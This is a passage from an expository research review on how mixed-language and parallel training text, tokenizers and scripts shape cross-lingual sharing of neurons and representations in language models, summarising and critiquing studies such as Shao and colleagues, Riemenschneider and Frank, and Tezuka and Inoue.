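Interest in mixed-language text began when models trained on supposedly English text handled other languages surprisingly well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six English corpora. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages, less than 1% of its text. RoBERTa, an English model, was better at predicting hidden words in languages that had more text in its training corpus, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.7.

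These results mostly concern the amount of foreign text, not co-occurrence. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read samples of the lines classified as foreign and found that most were entirely in another language and only a few mixed it with English. They also didn't retrain a model without the foreign text.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) measured how often languages co-occur in the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They split the text into documents or fragments of up to 2,048 tokens and looked for English alongside any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. They found more than 30 million translation pairs in total. They call this "incidental bilingualism" because nobody put the translations there on purpose.

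Much of the bilingual text contained no translations. In a sample of 100 English-French pieces, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained passages that were related in meaning but not translations. In 24, unrelated French and English text appeared on the same page, and in 21 one language appeared only in names or references. Ten showed people switching between languages in conversation, and the other five were errors.

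Languages with more text in the corpus also had more bilingual text, with a correlation of 0.94, so the effects of co-occurrence and of having more text are hard to separate in an ordinary corpus. To separate them, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models and replaced the examples containing translations, about 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while that of an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

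### Finding and sorting the mixed documents

Shao and colleagues started with 60 billion tokens of web text in each of four languages: English, German, Spanish and French. To find documents that mixed English and French, for example, they took these steps:

1. Split each document into sentences and use a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence is to be English or French.
2. Average the estimates over the document, giving longer sentences more weight, and rescale them to add up to 1.
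3. Compute the entropy of the result and keep documents that score above 0.1.
4. Ask a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, whether each remaining document really contains both languages and how the two parts are related.

If *p* is the document's share of French after step 2, the entropy is

*H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)*

With natural logarithms, *H* passes 0.1 when *p* is about 2%, so a few French sentences in a long English article are enough to exceed that value. Step 3 kept 5% of the corpus, and step 4 reduced this to about 2%. The rate ranged from 1.6% for English and Spanish to 2.8% for English and German. Because the classifier judges whole sentences, the filter probably often missed single foreign words inside a sentence.

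The language model sorted the mixed documents into three kinds:

| Kind | Share of mixed documents | Content | Typical sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel | 14% | The same content in both languages, paragraph by paragraph | Thesis abstracts, dictionaries, Airbnb listings |
| Code-switching | 72% | Related content that isn't a translation | Pinterest pages, forums, shopping sites |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | Unrelated content | Advertisements, menus, error messages |

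Parallel documents therefore make up only about 0.3% of the corpus. Code-switching usually means alternating between languages in a conversation, but the category here also includes documents such as an English article that quotes a song in another language.

### Translation collapses

For each of the three language pairs, Shao and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 1.35 billion parameters and 24 layers. They trained one on all the web text, one on the text without mixed-language documents, and the other two on that reduced text plus either the parallel or the code-switching documents. The table gives averages over the language pairs. Its last column averages the 17 scores reported for understanding and reasoning tests in German, Spanish and French.

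| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | Passage in one language, question and answer in another | Question in one language, passage and answer in another | Understanding and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All web text | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 39.8 |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 | 39.8 |
| Parallel documents added back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 | 39.5 |
| Code-switching documents added back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 40.0 |

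Parallel documents restored most of the lost translation ability, although they were only about a fifth as numerous as code-switching documents. Code-switching documents produced a small average gain. They improved translation by 3.4 to 7.7 points for French and Spanish, depending on the direction, but made almost no difference for German.

The stable scores in the last column are weak evidence of sharing between languages. Each model was trained on about 60 billion tokens of the language being tested, so it could have learned to answer German questions from German text alone. Some scores were also close to chance, such as about 50% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The two question-answering tests are more informative because they require both languages. Without mixed-language documents, the score fell by about 3 points on one test and rose by 1.5 on the other.

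Some of the drop in translation performance came from answering in the wrong language. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English to German, the model trained on all web text produced German 87% of the time, compared with 44% for the model trained without mixed-language documents. Most of the other outputs were in English, even though each prompt included five examples of the task.

The German translations were also worse. They usually kept the main point of a sentence but lost detail, as when "kids" became *Familie* (family). For outputs in German alone, the BLEU score fell from 17.4 to 7.7. (A caption in the paper gives 25.1 and 18.5. If those are right, outputs in the wrong language accounted for more of the overall loss.) A model that fails to switch into German may still represent what the English sentence means, so the fall in translation scores overstates how separately the model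 represented the languages.

### Sentences stay aligned better than words

Shao and colleagues collected the models' internal vectors for 3,000 pairs of translated sentences and 2,000 pairs of translated words. They then measured how often the vector closest to that of a sentence or word belonged to its translation.

| Layer | Sentences, all web text | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, all web text | Words, no mixed documents |
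| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

In the middle of the network, removing mixed documents barely affected sentence matching but clearly reduced word matching, which fell by half in layer 6. Sentences are probably easier to match because approximate links between many words can add up. If the vector for "kids" is near that of *Familie* instead of *Kinder*, the whole sentence may still be closer to its own translation than to any other.

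These results count against the document version of partitioned updates, at least for the meaning of sentences. Removing nearly all the documents that contain both languages from the training text does not separate the two languages' representations of a sentence. Co-occurrence seems to matter more for linking individual words, though the kind of document matters there too. Code-switching documents put the two languages together far more often than parallel documents do, but they helped translation much less.

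The filter checked only for English paired with another language. This matters little here, because each model was trained on English and one other language. A model trained on the released four-language corpus would still train on documents that mix French and German, for example.

A larger limitation is that the experiment provides little evidence about neurons. Shao and colleagues did not count selective neurons or ablate any. They compared vectors that combine the contributions of many neurons, so two translations can have similar vectors even if partly different neurons produced them.

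### Counting neurons with and without translations

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) did count neurons. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, two unrelated languages that both use the Latin alphabet. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of a model's text. Apart from these pairs, the two languages appeared in the same 2,048-token chunk only when a web page contained both. To keep the subject matter similar, 5% of each model's text came from the same collection of translations.

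For each neuron, they ranked English and Finnish test sentences by the neuron's average activation and computed the ranking's average precision for a chosen language. This is about 0.5 if the ranking is unrelated to language, and 1 if every sentence in the chosen language ranks above every sentence in the other. The table shows how many of each model's 132,096 neurons reached each of two thresholds.

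| Share of translated pairs | Finnish, at least 0.75 | Finnish, at least 0.90 | English, at least 0.75 | English, at least 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4,666 | 496 | 3,448 | 317 |
| 1% | 4,485 | 423 | 3,208 | 274 |
| 2% | 4,538 | 398 | 3,165 | 243 |
| 5% | 4,531 | 437 | 3,201 | 279 |

The model without translated pairs had the most selective neurons, as the document hypothesis predicts, but the differences were small. Adding pairs reduced the count by 3–8% at the lower threshold and by 12–23% at the higher one, where the model with 5% pairs had more selective neurons than the model with 2%. At a threshold of 0.99, the difference disappeared. Each condition had only one model, so some of the variation may be chance.

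In all four models, about 38% of neurons hardly distinguished the two languages (an average precision of 0.55 or less for both). The measured correlation between the two languages' representations also peaked at about the same level in every model. Co-occurrence may therefore slightly reduce the number of selective neurons, but these models developed many shared neurons without deliberately paired text. Leino and Tiedemann acknowledge that their web corpora may have contained some translations.

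### When the scripts differ

All four languages in the study by Shao and colleagues use the Latin alphabet, and each model used one tokenizer for both of its languages. Names, numbers and related words can therefore link the two languages even when no document contains both. The cloned copies of English had no such links, and facts did not transfer between them. A pair such as English and Chinese has some of these links, but fewer than the pairs in the study.

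Removing mixed documents harmed that pair much more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. About 0.4% of the English documents contained some Chinese, while about 51% of the Chinese documents contained some English, often just a name such as "Microsoft". The researchers replaced all these documents with unmixed ones. As a control, they replaced the same number of unmixed documents with other unmixed ones.

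| Training text | Chinese perplexity | Alignment score | Accuracy on Chinese tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 41.2 | 0.66 | 36.9% |
| Control | 40.5 | 0.66 | 37.9% |
| No mixed documents | 66.0 | 0.43 | 32.8% |

The alignment score is based on the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other, checked in both directions. It fell from 0.66 to 0.43, while sentence alignment for the European languages barely changed.

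Script is only one possible reason for the contrast. Chinese made up about 1% of the training text, so the model could benefit more from English than a model trained on equal amounts of both languages. Removing mixed documents also replaced half of the Chinese text, compared with about 2% of the text in the European experiment. Chinese documents that contain English may cover different subjects, such as technology, than those that don't, and the control doesn't account for this.

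Wang and colleagues also found that artificial code-switching helped. They used language models to insert Chinese words and sentences into English documents. On Chinese tests, 100 million tokens of inserted Chinese helped at least as much as 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text. Replacing English with Chinese worked better than adding a translation in brackets after it. When they tested each kind of natural mixed text separately, sentences followed by their translations were the least useful for lowering Chinese perplexity. Parallel text can evidently be best for learning to translate but not for other forms of transfer.

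A smaller experiment separates the effect of script from that of the amount of text. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained models with about 98 million parameters on equal shares of English, Dutch and Chinese. In one corpus, every document was in a single language. In the other, a language model had translated some words in a third of the documents and about half of the sentences in another third. The researchers tested how often a sentence's vector was closest to that of its translation among 997 candidates. For English and Chinese, this happened 5.5% of the time without mixed text and 61.4% of the time with it, when training moved from mixed words to mixed sentences and then to unmixed documents. Even without mixed text, English and Dutch aligned far better than English and Chinese.

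This supports the idea that shared tokens can partly substitute for mixed documents, although Dutch is also much more closely related to English than Chinese is. Mixing was also far more common than in web text. Two thirds of the documents contained two languages, compared with about 2% in the corpus that Shao and colleagues filtered.

Rooryck and colleagues made a "word salad" corpus by putting random words from another language into a third of the documents. The two languages now often appeared in the same document, but their sentences did not align as they did with coherent code-switching, where the inserted words made sense in context. Coherent code-switching also brought words that had never appeared in a mixed passage closer to their translations, by 4.5 percentile points on average compared with 6.4 for inserted words, so the models learned more than a list of word pairs.

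*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports that code-switching improved sentence alignment strongly for English and Dutch but less for English and Chinese. For individual words, the change was larger for English and Chinese.

Tokenization can also change how much two languages share. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on English and one other language, using the same corpora but four different tokenizers. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages can represent each one with longer, more meaningful tokens.

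They then looked for the 100 neurons most important for recalling a fact in each language. To measure sharing, they ablated the neurons found in one language and measured the damage to recall of the same fact in the other language. They divided this by the damage from ablating the other language's own neurons, after subtracting the damage from ablating neurons for a different fact. A ratio of 1 means that ablating either set does equal damage.

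With the 419-language tokenizer, the ratio was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizer, German reached 0.61, French 0.56 and Arabic 0.33. Chinese showed little consistent change. Some of the increase occurred because better tokenization produced better models, but half to two thirds of the estimated effect remained after von Rad and colleagues controlled for this. Neuron sharing can therefore change substantially without any deliberate change in which languages share documents.

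Even with the best tokenizer, Arabic shared less with English than French or German did, so unequal vocabularies can't fully explain the gap between scripts. But with only two languages in each group, the experiment can't separate the effect of script from other differences.

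## What languages share, and when they come to share it

Von Rad and colleagues measured how many neurons different languages share at the end of training. Riemenschneider and Frank's *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* tracked sharing during training and found that the neurons for a concept such as "earthquake" overlapped little between languages early on and more later. If updates were partitioned, we would expect the overlap to shrink over training instead.

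### Concept neurons in three models

Riemenschneider and Frank used two versions of BLOOM, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, because its developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. There were few of these, so they also trained their own model, with about 257 million parameters, on equal amounts of data from 16 languages, four written in Cyrillic and the rest in Latin script. They saved checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and also every 5,000 steps.

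For the smaller BLOOM, the researchers chose 200 word meanings and collected English sentences from Wikipedia, 100 to 1,000 with each meaning and 1,000 without it. They used a model to translate all the sentences into the other languages. Within each language, they ranked the sentences by a neuron's highest activation and computed the average precision, the measure Leino and Tiedemann used to find neurons for Finnish. Both groups of sentences are in the same language, so a neuron that merely detects Spanish would not score highly for "earthquake". For each meaning in each language, the 500 highest-scoring neurons became the concept neurons.

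Late in training, two languages shared 83 of their 500 neurons for a concept, averaged over all language pairs and concepts. Riemenschneider and Frank call this substantial given the model's more than 200 million feed-forward parameters, but the overlap is better compared with the number of neurons, about 98,000. Two random sets of 500 would share two or three neurons, so the overlap is about 30 times what chance would produce. Still, about five sixths of the concept neurons differ between two languages. Translated sentences also keep many names and numbers, so some shared "earthquake" neurons may respond to the names of places where earthquakes happen.

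Most of the increase in the smaller BLOOM came between steps 1,000 and 100,000, and the next 300,000 steps changed little. The layers with the most concept neurons also changed. At step 1,000 these neurons were concentrated in the first layer, where the model has little information beyond the tokens themselves. Later, the overlap between languages was greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The larger BLOOM showed the same trends.

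A probe trained to identify the language of a text showed a matching change. At step 1,000, it did well in every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, then fell until layer 14. It recovered in the final layers, where BLOOM's language-specific neurons are. The languages may be separate early in training partly because token vectors start out random.

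Languages with a common script tended to have more similar concept neurons, but shared tokens don't explain the whole pattern. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu are related languages of southern India with four different scripts, and their concept neurons were highly similar. In the researchers' own model, the concept neurons of Germanic and Romance languages were more similar to each other than to those of Bantu languages such as Zulu, although all use Latin letters.

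### Steering with concept neurons

To test what the concept neurons do, Riemenschneider and Frank fixed the 500 neurons for a concept at their typical values for that concept and generated text from the smaller BLOOM model. The prompt was only a start-of-text marker, so it didn't suggest a language. When they fixed the neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model produced Spanish text about earthquakes at step 10,000, but English text about earthquakes when they repeated the procedure at step 400,000. Across 200 concepts, the output from "Spanish" neurons was mostly Spanish at the earlier checkpoint and mostly English at the later one.

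This is good evidence that the later neurons encode the concept but not the language. It doesn't rule out that they favour a language, because a model with no other cue may default to the most common language in its training text. Neurons found with Swahili sentences rarely produced Swahili at any checkpoint.

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the growth in sharing to compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by merging its languages. The timing is compatible with this explanation, but they did not vary capacity while holding the training text fixed. Howe and Wingate ran that test with copies of English, and even their smallest models did not fully merge the copies.

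### Tracing predictions back to training examples

In an earlier study, *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) measured sharing by identifying which training examples had most influenced a model's answer and which languages those examples were in. They further trained XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on 2,000 examples in each of five languages. They did this for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a product review is positive.

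For each language, they removed the least important attention heads, the units that make up the attention parts, 10% at a time until performance fell to 95% of its original level. The remaining heads were that language's subnetwork. They then estimated the influence of each training example on each test example by

*influence = Σ cos(g_train, g_test)*

where *g_train* and *g_test* are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, and the sum runs over checkpoints from each pass through the data. A high value means that learning from the training example also reduced the loss on the test example. This is close to the overlap between updates on which the partitioned-updates account depends.

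For each test example, the researchers took the 100 most influential training examples and counted how many came from each language. If language made no difference, each would supply 20. For German reviews, 33% of the influential examples were German and 17% were English when the full model was used. With only the German subnetwork active, the shares rose to 35% and 24%. Across the three tasks, using a language's subnetwork usually raised that language's share by 1 to 8 percentage points. The researchers also tested random subnetworks of the same size for German on one task, and these never raised the German share.

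So the subnetworks were slightly specialised and still relied heavily on other languages. The method may overstate the sharing, because the model was learning the same task in all five languages, which gives their gradients something in common. In two of the tasks, the training examples were also translations of one another. The study covers attention heads and a short second phase of training, so it provides little evidence about how neurons formed during pretraining.

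Choenni and colleagues also tried to strengthen the separation by letting each language update only its own subnetwork. But several subnetworks came to rely less on data in their own language, and accuracy improved. When they used random subnetworks for paraphrase recognition, 97% of the influential examples for the English subnetwork were in English, but average accuracy across languages was only about 56%, compared with 78% for subnetworks chosen by importance.

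### Into and out of a shared middle

Concept neurons overlap most in the middle layers. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that some neurons move a sentence's vector from its own language's region into a common region, and that others move it back out. They compared 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors formed separate groups in the first layers, converged in the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English.

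To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by how far its contribution moved the vector towards a target:

*score = average of [cos(h + a v, c) − cos(h, c)]*

Here *h* is the vector entering the feed-forward part, *a v* is the neuron's activation times its outgoing weights, and *c* is the average vector for the target region. For inbound neurons (layers 1 to 20), that average covered English sentences and their translations. For outbound neurons (layers 21 to 32), it covered only the other language. The researchers kept the top 1,000 neurons of each kind for each language, about 0.2% of the model's neurons.

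Dutch and Italian shared about 860 of their 1,000 inbound neurons, and Japanese and Dutch shared about 560. For outbound neurons, Dutch and Italian shared about 680, and Japanese and Dutch about 370. Japanese and Dutch rarely appear in the same document and use different scripts, so even 370 is far more than one would expect from separate updates. However, English makes up half of the inbound target for every language, so some of the inbound overlap is automatic.

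The next table shows how closely the neurons' activations depended on whether a sentence was in the given language, and how setting the inbound neurons to zero affected scores on a general knowledge test. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The test scores cover only questions that the intact model answered fairly well.

| Language | Dependence on language, inbound | Dependence on language, outbound | Score, intact | Fall without inbound neurons | Fall without random neurons |
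| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Italian | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The outbound neurons were more language-specific than the inbound ones, and Tezuka and Inoue suggest that many of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies are outbound. That would explain why activating such neurons changes the language of an answer so easily, and why ablating them can raise perplexity while leaving much of the model's comprehension intact.

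The damage to Dutch and Italian is hard to reconcile with the rest of the hypothesis. If those languages already lie close to the shared region, they should depend least on the inbound neurons, yet they lost the most. Some of the inbound neurons may be active on nearly all inputs, in which case removing them would do general harm that the random baseline doesn't capture.

### Neurons common to some languages

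Many neurons are shared by several languages but not all. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, studied a version of Mistral 7B trained to solve mathematical problems in ten languages. They selected neurons with a variant of LAPE and divided them into those often active in exactly one language and those often active in several but not all. They set the neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points, counting an answer as correct only if it was in the right language.

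| Language | Without its single-language neurons | Without its partly shared neurons as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | −1 |
| Spanish | +1 | −4 |
| French | −6 | −15 |
| German | −5 | −18 |
| Russian | −3 | −42 |
| Chinese | −1 | −38 |
| Japanese | 0 | −53 |
| Bengali | −9 | −36 |
| Thai | −22 | −52 |
| Swahili | +1 | −2 |

Removing the neurons for a single language made little difference except in Thai, while the partly shared neurons mattered far more. The second column involves removing more neurons, but general damage can't explain the larger effect, since English accuracy changed by at most 2 points whichever language's set the researchers removed.

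In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, removing Bengali's partly shared neurons lowered scores by 36 points in Bengali, 32 in Japanese and 40 in Thai. This contradicts their claim that removing one language's partly shared neurons has no significant effect on the other languages. The three languages are unrelated, use different scripts and seldom appear in the same document, so ancestry, script and shared documents do not explain why they rely on the same neurons. Mistral's tokenizer splits characters missing from its vocabulary into bytes, which may give the three languages more in common than their scripts suggest. Some of the lost points may also come from correct answers given in the wrong language.

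### More sharing in a larger model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that larger models share more between languages, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of neurons forced languages to share. The study examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using features similar to those from a sparse autoencoder. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Other features, specific to each language, then turned the idea of largeness into the right word.

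To measure sharing more broadly, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects, along with their translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The improvement was especially clear for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, and sharing was again highest in the middle layers.

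The two models may differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It also concerns features, which can spread over many neurons. Even so, it adds to the evidence against scarcity as the main reason for sharing.

Although the languages shared features for largeness, these features had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English was in some sense the default output. This is consistent with BLOOM's Spanish neurons producing English text.

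### A second language changes English

Sharing could also affect a model's strongest language. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters, all with the same design and tokenizer. Some were trained only on English. The others were trained on English and one of eight languages: Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Indonesian, Persian or Ukrainian. Training alternated between blocks of English and blocks of the second language, which left little opportunity for the two to appear in the same text.

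The researchers asked whether 1,000 English concepts occupied the same positions in a bilingual model as in an English-only one. Two models trained separately use different coordinates, so the researchers first found the rotation that best matched their vectors for 3,000 other common words. They then placed each concept on 50 scales between opposites, such as red and white. For each scale,

*disagreement = average of |position in model A − position in model B|*

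For example, "wedding dress" might be closer to "red" in a model that had also learned Chinese. Models also differ by chance, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows the median remaining disagreement.

| What the models had in common | English steps, English-only and bilingual | Total steps, English-only and bilingual | Same English documents | Different English documents |
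| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of English | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 and 1,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

All 32 comparisons, four for each second language, were above zero, although some estimates were imprecise. On average, the disagreement was largest in the middle layers, even after the researchers adjusted for vector length. By contrast, the vectors for single tokens at the input hardly differed.

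Neither row completely isolates the effect of the second language. In the upper row, the bilingual model trained for twice as long, and in the lower row it saw half as much English. Comparing English-only models trained for 1,500 and 3,000 steps would show how much difference training time makes. Another measure, based on each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, showed less extra disagreement in the middle of the network than at the input. The result therefore depends partly on the scales, which the researchers wrote themselves.

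Mukherjee and colleagues also report that some concepts moved in opposite directions depending on the second language. They trained each bilingual combination from only one random start, so any one of these movements could be due to chance.

The experiment is hard to reconcile with any account in which English and Chinese simply train separate weights, because training on Chinese should then not affect English. It doesn't prove that the two languages share neurons for meaning, because Chinese could also take over neurons that English would otherwise have used. That would affect English even if every neuron ended up serving only one language. Mukherjee and colleagues list such competition among the possible causes. Their models were also trained on only about 100 million tokens, so they may be closer to the early stage of BLOOM's training, when languages shared less, than to the later one.

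### Facts found in only one language

Range independence predicts shared neurons for content that appears in every language, but it allows language and content to mix when a fact appears in only one. Suppose French makes up 20% of a corpus and a fact appears in 1% of passages, all of them French. With one neuron for French and one for the fact, each with an activation of 0 or 1, the average squared activations add to 0.21. If the French neuron is inactive whenever the fact appears, the total falls to 0.20, and no information is lost because the fact implies that the passage is French. A fact that also appears in English doesn't allow this reduction, because it no longer identifies the language.

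So a neuron for a fact known only from French text should also indicate that the text is French. But the predicted saving for a single fact is tiny, so it might have no effect in a language model.

Models often fail to carry such facts across languages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) tests whether models recall facts about particular countries equally well in different languages, and concludes that they often rely on memorisation specific to one language. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) likewise describes factual knowledge as closely tied to the language of the question. The best-controlled evidence still comes from Gaber and colleagues, whose invented facts hardly transferred between English and Arabic.

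Some facts do transfer between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through training. Recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in the training text, whatever the language. But the model could also recall some facts in languages where they were rare, mostly through transfer from English, and especially when the facts involved names. Names often keep the same spelling across languages, so shared tokens may help, as they did in the experiments with copies of English.

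These studies measure answers, and a wrong answer doesn't show where a fact is stored. If a model learned a fact in French but answers an English question about it wrongly, the fact could be in neurons that are active only on French text, or in neurons shared by every language but not activated by the English question.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer because it covers neurons. A relation is a type of fact, such as the link between a country and its capital. The researchers used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons for each relation in a 7-billion-parameter model, switched them off, and asked about the same relation in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Accuracy fell in nearly all these languages, although it was often already low in Chinese and Japanese. But people write about capitals in every language, so range independence predicts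 sharing here anyway.

To test directly whether facts learned from one language stay in that language's neurons, researchers could insert some invented facts into the training data in French only and others, equally often, in both French and English. They could then ablate the French-selective neurons and check whether the model lost more of the French-only facts when questioned in French. No published study seems to have done this.
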